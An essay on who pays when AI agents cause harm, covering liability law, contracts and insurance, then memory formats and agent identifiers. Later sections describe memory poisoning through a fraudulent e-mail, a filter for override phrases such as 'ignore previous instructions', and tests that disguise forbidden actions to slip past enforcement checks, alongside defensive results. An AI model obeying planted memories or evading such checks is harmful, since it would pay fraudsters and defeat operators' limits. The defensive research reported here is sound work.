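In an American negligence case, Anna would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her injury. An analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A seller that moved a health assistant to a new model without testing whether it handled allergies safely would be an obvious defendant.

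Negligence law can apply to people whom the EU Directive doesn't cover. A hobbyist who gives an agent dangerous access and then ignores the agent can be negligent even if they sell nothing. The injured person can also subpoena evidence from companies that are not defendants, so Anna could seek lab A's records without suing it. But she would have to prove carelessness, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

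State product liability law can make a company pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of Sewell Setzer III. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, an assistant that mixed up Anna's allergies would be easier to challenge than one that repeated bad advice from a book.

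The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the family alleged that Google had supplied technology and helped integrate its models into the app. That reasoning would help Anna less against a lab that rented out a general-purpose model and had no part in designing the assistant. The companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeals court issued a ruling that would bind other courts.

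### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. An employer, for example, is generally liable for harm an employee does in the course of the job. These rules do not easily fit AI agents, because the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool that cannot itself be a principal or an agent.

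Although a victim therefore cannot simply treat the software as the operator's employee, the operator cannot escape responsibility by claiming that the software acted independently. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

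A software company can sometimes be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, also in 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which sells recruitment software. A model provider would usually be further from the operator's decisions, because it sells the same service to everyone and may not know what job the AI agent does.

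Most states have adopted a model law under which an automated system can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If a purchasing agent ordered 100 laptops by mistake after moving to a new AI model, its owner might still have to honour the order. The law on mistakes could help the owner, particularly if the seller should have noticed the error.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

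Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 created, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes it as narrow.

In Anna's case, the rule would cover the seller and both labs. None could blame the assistant by arguing that it had changed through its own experience. Each could still argue that it did not cause the injury, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than another company. Lab B could blame the false entry, the seller could blame lab A for writing it, and lab A could point to the seller's failure to check it.

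The law therefore closes a gap that would have grown as agents became more independent, but it does little about the harder problem of several companies blaming one another. It also creates no new duty of care, so Anna would still have to prove negligence or a product defect.

California also divides losses differently from the EU. In a negligence case, each defendant can owe all of the financial losses but only its own share of pain and suffering. If Anna had $50,000 in financial losses and $10,000 in pain and suffering, and the seller was 70% at fault, the seller could owe her up to $57,000. She would have to collect the other $3,000 from lab A.

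### How contracts shift the loss

A contract cannot take away Anna's rights under the Directive, but it can change which company ultimately pays. In their business terms, labs have typically provided models without guaranteeing accuracy, made the customer responsible for checking the output, and limited their own liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Many also require the customer to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the lab.

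Suppose the seller paid lab A €1,000 a month from January to April, a total of €4,000. A court holds lab A responsible for €18,000 of Anna's loss, but the seller has already paid her in full. If national law upholds the limit, the seller can recover only €4,000 from lab A and bears the remaining €56,000.

Moving an agent can shrink that protection further. If the contract counts the 12 months back from the date of the claim, the limit falls each month after the operator leaves and reaches zero after a year. A false memory can last much longer. Before leaving, an operator should check how the lab's contract measures the limit.

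Under the Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component turns out to be defective. Such an agreement could protect a start-up that supplies the memory service, while Anna would keep her full claim against both companies. The Directive does not give large labs the same express protection, so any limit on what they must repay depends more on national contract law.

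Contracts matter most for financial losses because the Directive does not cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Consumer protection or banking law may sometimes override such terms, but a business customer could have to bear the whole loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms, while a small firm usually has to accept the lab's standard contract or use another model.

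### What should replace the present rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, including claims for losses that product liability law excludes. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October parliamentary debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act is mainly about preventing harm, so it would not by itself get Anna her €60,000.

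In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, how to divide responsibility along the supply chain.

One option is to make the operator liable, since the operator controls the agent and an injured person would have only one party to find. The best objection is that operators may have little money and cannot repair a rented model. If they bear every loss, labs have less reason to make models safer. Supporters can reply that operators would recover money from labs whose models were at fault and would avoid labs with bad records. That reply holds only if operators' contracts with labs do not waive the right to recover, and it does not help people harmed by agents whose operators stay hidden.

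**Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should be liable.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law. Suppose the seller has 10,000 users and one in 20,000 suffers an injury like Anna's each year, for an expected annual loss of €30,000. The seller should add a screen that asks users to confirm their allergies, because the screen would prevent this loss for €5,000 a year, while lab A would have to spend €500,000 a year to stop its model from confusing allergies.

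But if 1,000 similar companies use model A, their screens would cost €5 million a year in total, and lab A could fix the model for a tenth of that. The answer depends on whether the court considers one seller or the whole market. This is the best objection to the rule, because companies could spend years arguing over costs that only they know. Legislators could respond by making the seller liable by default, so that Anna would not have to wait for that argument to end. The seller could then recover from the lab if it proved that the lab had a cheaper solution.

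Under **shared liability with required insurance**, companies would pay according to their part in the harm, and insurance would ensure that money was available. In Europe's motor insurance system, a guarantee fund compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents, financed by a small charge on model use, could compensate people when nobody can find who was responsible. The Directive already lets countries set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from a liable company, but only for damage from defective products.

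The best objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers cannot price an agent whose model, memory and permissions keep changing. Insurance can also make operators less careful, and people with home agents may not buy it. Insurers could cover only tested models and make operators pay the first part of each loss. Legislators could limit compulsory insurance to businesses whose agents give medical advice or control other people's money, where serious losses are most likely. A hobbyist's calendar agent would remain uninsured, but anyone it harmed could still sue for negligence.

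The most useful arrangement for an injured person is for the seller or professional operator to pay first and then have a right to recover from the labs, which contracts cannot reduce to a token amount. Compulsory insurance would make the injured person's claim worth more when the seller is small. Cases with hidden operators would still need a different solution, either a fund that compensates victims when the operator is unidentified or a way to trace the operator.

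## Proposed memory formats and agent identifiers

Even with better liability rules, Shambaugh would not have known who ran MJ Rathbun, and a court would not know which model recorded Anna's false allergy. Researchers and standards groups are working on both problems. Common memory formats would let an agent's records move between companies with their history attached, and agent identifiers would link an agent to a person or company responsible for it.

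### Four proposed formats

Memory products store records in incompatible ways, so an operator who changes products needs custom conversion software. Munirathinam (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *memorywire* that some information can be lost in conversion because the new product has nowhere to put it. Munirathinam designed memorywire as a format that any memory product could support. Ravindran (2026), who works at Microsoft, proposed a different format in *Portable Agent Memory*.

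Shah, South and colleagues (2025) introduced the Human Context Protocol in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab is developing it further. The protocol stores what a person wants AI services to know about them, so it would carry a user's preferences but not an agent's persona or unfinished work.

The fourth project is a community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. Anyone can join, and under W3C's *Charter* (2026) for the group, its reports can become W3C standards only if a formal working group takes them over. Russell Jackson proposed the group, chairs it, wrote the memory protocol it builds on and maintains software that uses that protocol. Jackson disclosed the software on the group's W3C page, *AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group*, and describes the group as vendor-neutral.

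| Project | What a record contains | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| W3C group | Owner, date, encrypted text, signature and technical details | Test data and pass criteria planned by mid-2027 |
| memorywire | Agent, type of memory and text, with optional source, confidence and expiry date | 16 checks on each of five storage systems |
| Portable Agent Memory | Text, date and links to earlier records, with one signature for the whole export | 50 tasks moved between three models |
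| Human Context Protocol | Text, date, source, category and confidence | A working prototype |

No major AI lab appears to have adopted any of these formats. Amazon's cloud business helped organise the workshop behind Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report on the Human Context Protocol, but this does not show that it uses the protocol in a product. Stanford HAI observes that the platforms best able to build detailed memories gain the most from keeping them non-portable.

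Ravindran's software connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Operators who hold their own memory files could therefore use it with Claude or GPT today, without waiting for the labs.

An operator who picks a memory format now may have to convert everything again later, because competing formats are still appearing. In July 2026, Kryvoblotskyi (2026) at the software company MacPaw published one with converters for ChatGPT and Claude memories, and acknowledged that no one had independently built software for it. Infantado and Leroux (2026) proposed another that month in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*.

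The W3C group's protocol is also still changing. Its author, Jackson, had submitted it for publication through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In July, the editor responsible removed the draft from the queue and recommended taking the work to the IETF's own groups. Jackson then told the community group that the May version would remain its reference text for now. Jackson (2026) has since published an October version of *The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol*, which covers services that hold the user's encryption keys and can read every memory.

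### What the tests found

Ravindran tested whether a second model could continue a first model's work after importing its memory. The 50 tasks consisted of 15 unfinished coding jobs, 20 sets of questions and 15 plans. The score for each move was:

transfer score = new model's success rate with the memory ÷ old model's success rate before the move

If the old model completed 16 of 20 tasks and the new one completed 14, the score would be 0.875.

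| Move | Coding | Questions | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| No memory | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Memory clearly helped, and facts moved better than plans. But Ravindran calls this a pilot, and newer models have replaced all three. The comparison was with a model that had no history. Giving the new model the same notes as plain text would have been a fairer test of the format, because plain text might have worked nearly as well. The score also depends on the models' abilities, so a much stronger new model could score well even if some of the memory was lost in the move.

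Condensing a long memory can make the new model's answers match the old one's less closely. When Ravindran cut the space for memory to a quarter in the move from Claude to GPT-4, a measure of this match fell from 0.91 to 0.71. An operator moving years of notes would face this problem more often than someone moving a few dozen records.

Munirathinam tested memorywire differently, by checking whether five storage systems could carry out the same instructions. Of the 80 checks, 68 passed and none failed. Munirathinam skipped the other 12 because of known limitations in the storage systems, including some that affect deletion. Cognee offered no way to delete a single record through its public interface. Three systems treated an expiry rule with no conditions as matching every record, so one careless request could erase an agent's memory and an investigator's evidence.

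### A sample memory record

The invented record below combines features from several of the proposals. It holds the false bank details that the bookkeeping agent saved before the firm switched from company A's model to company B's.

| Field | Example | Use to the new model or harness | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "The paper supplier's new account ends in 4471" | Supplies the fact | Shows what was false |
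| Author | The firm's bookkeeping agent | Shows that no employee wrote it | Shows where to start asking questions |
| Source | An e-mail from an outside address | Gives a reason to check first | Leads to the fraudulent e-mail |
| Date | 3 March, 10:14 | Shows how old the claim is | Places the error before the switch in May |
| Model in use | Company A's model, with its version | Little | Shows which lab may have the request and reply |
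| Permissions | May help draft a payment but not approve one | Tells the harness to ask a person | Shows whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| Later edits | Shortened on 12 May, with the original kept | Points to the full version | Shows whether the move changed the meaning |
| Signature | Made with the firm's key | Reveals tampering | Shows who vouched for the record |

The permissions field works only if the harness enforces it, because a model can fail to follow a written instruction not to approve payments. Ravindran's design puts permissions in separate signed tokens. A token can let another agent read a memory and build on it but not share it.

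An agent has little use for knowing which model wrote a memory, which may be why this information is easy to neglect. In Ravindran's example, the model's name appears once for the whole export. If the bookkeeping firm exported its memory this way in July, the March note would be attributed to company B's model, although company A's model wrote it. Each record should therefore include the name of the model that wrote it. This would take very little space, and without it a firm that has changed models three times might not know which lab to ask for logs.

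An investigator also needs to know what happened after the agent saved the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's actions, lists a memory's later influence among the things accountability requires, along with its source, how long it is valid and whether it conflicts with other records. A link from the March note to the June payment would help the firm find any other payments based on the same note. The Human Context Protocol's access log would show which agents had read a memory, but not whether they relied on it.

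Even a complete record may not explain an error. Goyal and Ray advise operators to check whether information was lost when the old model wrote the note, when the software searched for it or when the new model read it. They also recommend rebuilding the search index after changing models and keeping a protected copy of the original history where policy allows.

Keeping this much detail raises a privacy problem, because the source of a memory is often a private message. Stanford HAI wants each service to receive only what it needs for the task, and wants the format to separate what users said about themselves from what a model inferred. The new model might need only the supplier's bank details and a warning that they came from outside the firm. The e-mail could stay in the firm's files until an investigator had a reason to see it.

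### What a signature proves

To sign a record, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the record changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Ravindran's format, each record also contains the hashes of the records it came from, so if someone changed the stored e-mail, it would no longer match the hash stored with the bank details. Ravindran altered records in 1,000 trials, and the software detected every change.

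None of this would have protected the bookkeeping firm. Its agent would have signed the fraudster's bank details in March along with everything else, and the signature would still have been valid in June. A signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true or safe to act on. Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *WebAgents* about signed packages of agent instructions, which can come from an untrustworthy signer.

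It can also be unclear who signed a memory. In Jackson's October draft, the memory service signs for the user, so a valid signature shows only that the service accepted someone's login. If the operator holds the key instead, a dishonest operator could rewrite an embarrassing memory and sign the new version.

Jackson's protocol makes it harder to hide the deletion of an agent's memories, because the service adds a signed receipt to a public log whenever it saves or deletes one. The receipts do not reveal the text, and they stay in the log after a deletion. If MJ Rathbun's operator had used such a service, the log would have shown when the agent's memories disappeared, but not what they contained. The log also lets strangers see when someone's agent is saving memories, which some users would not want. Jackson suggests using separate identities for different purposes.

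Ravindran's software has a second defence, which labels imported memories as data and disables phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It stopped all 200 attacks in Ravindran's test. But the fraudster's note contained only a plausible account number, so the software would have found no suspicious phrase to disable.

Knowing a memory's source may be more useful. Munirathinam planted 30 malicious entries in a memory store and scored seven ways of cleaning it on how well they removed bad memories, kept good ones and prevented the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything therefore both scored zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

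No automatic method could remove instructions embedded in an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source without also losing useful memories, so memorywire sets those cases aside for a person to review. Munirathinam also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the gap between the two scores is a good reason to keep the source field when an agent moves.

### Identifiers and registers

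A detailed memory record does not help an injured person who cannot find whoever has it. Alan Chan and co-authors worked on this problem in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), where they considered identifiers that would tell people which agent they were dealing with, alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. They later included identifiers in a broader plan, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Dey and Viradecha summarise that plan's three functions in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) as establishing who is responsible for an action, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and correcting harm.

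Suppose an operator proves their identity to a hosting company, which gives the agent a credential with a random-looking number. When the agent opens an account on a website, it presents the credential and the website saves the number. If the agent later defames someone, the victim can give the number to the hosting company, and a court can order the company to name the operator. The public never sees the name. This process doesn't depend on the agent's model.

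Existing registers do not necessarily identify who is responsible for an agent. Dey and Viradecha describe the Almanac, a register belonging to the agent hosting platform Agentverse, which listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. It records an agent's address, how to contact it and what it can do. Those details help other software use the agent, but someone harmed by it would need the name of a responsible person or of a company that knows who that person is. Dey and Viradecha also consider it unresolved whether an agent created on Agentverse could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's platform.

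The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building on identity systems that organisations already use for employees and software. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents, controlling their access and recording their actions, and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. This approach suits a company that wants to know which of its own agents opened a file, but is less useful to a stranger harmed by a hobbyist's agent. Companies also do not generally have to follow NIST's guidance.

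According to slides from a July meeting, one IETF group handles the identity of agents and other software, and another handles authorisation. A proposed third group would handle communication between agents. An operator may eventually need to combine the work of all three, since verifying an agent's identity does not determine whether it should get access.

### The governable individual

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding kind of identity in *Governable Individuals*. They designed it for robots that keep learning, but it also covers a change of model. The operator writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, what types of memory it keeps and who can update it. A hash of that document becomes the agent's public identity.

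The agent can learn new skills within those limits without changing its identity. Gaining new powers or moving to a new model supplier requires the operator's signature and changes the public hash. The bookkeeping firm would have had to sign for the switch from company A to company B, leaving a dated record that neither the firm nor the agent could remove unnoticed.

Separate software enforces the limits by checking what each action would do. Qin and colleagues made 32 attempts to get around such checks, for example by disguising a forbidden action under another name. Software that checked only the names of actions let 75% through. Two better checks let through 50% and 25%. A check that tracked each action's actual effects stopped all 32, but only for a restricted set of actions in a test environment. Nobody has a reliable way to determine the effects of everything a general-purpose agent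 might do.

Qin and colleagues also tried a simpler solution, which was to teach models a specific rule. Small models became more cautious in general but did not reliably apply the rule to new cases. More advanced models made sensible choices with or without the rule, so teaching it had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that an operator can't rely on training alone to control what an agent is authorised to do.

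In a third experiment, the most relevant to agents that change models, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 questions about how an agent should behave. The two models gave identical answers, so the test could not detect one replacing the other. A harder test might distinguish them. Wei and colleagues found large differences between other models when they hid instructions in ordinary work. But any fixed test can miss differences it does not measure.

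The design has a similar blind spot, because an operator can sign for a new supplier only if they know about the change, and a lab may update the model behind an unchanged name. Anyone who holds the key can sign, so a hidden operator would stay hidden unless someone had checked their identity first. If the bookkeeping firm had authorised its agent to pay suppliers at any account, the June payment would have been within the limits.

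Qin and colleagues disclose that they built some of the systems they describe, and they know of no test that has followed one agent through its whole working life under this scheme. They also worry that operators who have to sign too often will stop reading what they sign, and suggest a lighter approval for routine changes within limits the operator has already accepted. This could cover a switch to a backup model.

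### What survives a change of model

| Method | What it identifies | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name or number | An entry in a register | Survives, but the entry may describe the old model |
| Delegated credential | Permission from a person or firm | Survives, even if the new model is easier to trick |
| Fingerprint of the model's weights | One exact model | Fails, and customers cannot compute it for a rented model |
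| Behaviour test | Answers to a fixed set of questions | May miss the change |
| Signed agent package | A published set of instructions | Survives, and the software running it can record the model |
| Governable individual | Limits the operator has signed | Survives, with a new signature for a new supplier |

A registered name stays the same through every change of model because it contains no information about the model, so persistence alone is not enough for accountability. The operator's identifier should stay the same, and a dated record should show each change.

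Fenoglio and colleagues show how software could keep such a record. They ran three signed agent packages, unchanged, on a Qwen model on a local computer and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Before each run, the software saved a plan naming the model the user had approved, and it stopped if the plan no longer matched. In their test, it blocked all 716 rule violations and accepted all 295 legitimate requests. The researchers designed both the software and the test, but the basic method would be simple for other developers to copy.

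### Objections to identifying agents

Anonymity protects innocent people as well as wrongdoers. A worker might use an agent to publish evidence of an employer's misconduct, or someone escaping an abusive partner might use one to look for housing. A public register of operators would put both of these people at risk. It would also give criminals a list of people whose agents hold passwords and private files.

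One reply is to require identification only when an agent seeks access to payments or accounts. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) similarly argues that identifiers seem most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. An agent that summarises news on its owner's laptop would need no identifier. For payments, the extra loss of privacy is small because banks already verify their customers' identities.

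Accounts are a harder case than payments because almost everything an agent does online involves an account. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to submit code, so a rule limited to payments would not have helped Shambaugh. But a rule covering every account could end anonymous publishing by agents. A reasonable compromise is a credential like the hosting company's, which lets an operator stay pseudonymous unless a court orders the issuer to name them. This would still be risky where courts are not independent, so people there need services that let them publish text without a credential.

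The burden on open-source developers depends on who has to do the checking. If every harness developer had to verify users and maintain a register, many volunteer projects would close or ignore the rule. If banks and large hosts did the checking, a harness would only have to store a credential and present it when asked. Memory formats also take little work to implement, since Ravindran's open-source software is only about 2,500 lines long. Compulsory certification would be much more expensive, and even a fee that is trivial for Microsoft could stop a student from releasing a useful tool.

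Dishonest operators will not register their agents, which is a strong objection to any plan that relies on a complete register. But a bank can refuse an agent that has no credential even if the register is incomplete. The remaining weakness is that an agent can log in with its owner's password. Separate logins for agents would make this less tempting but could not prevent it, and better detection could inconvenience people who use screen readers or other automated tools. An unregistered agent could also publish on its owner's website.

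Large companies may shape the standards to suit themselves. Dey and Viradecha note that the agent identity systems offered by major cloud companies are proprietary. If Microsoft's credential worked best with Microsoft's agents, a small competitor could lose customers even if it met every safety requirement.

The usual replies are public standards, royalty-free patents and a choice of credential issuers. The W3C group has open membership and public discussion, but Jackson's several roles in it show that openness alone does not make a standard independent. Software from several unrelated developers passing the same public tests would be better evidence of independence. The large companies also need to take part, because a bank has little reason to accept a credential that few agents carry. Regulators could help by requiring banks and platforms to accept credentials from any issuer that meets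 published conditions, including issuers that serve small developers for free.
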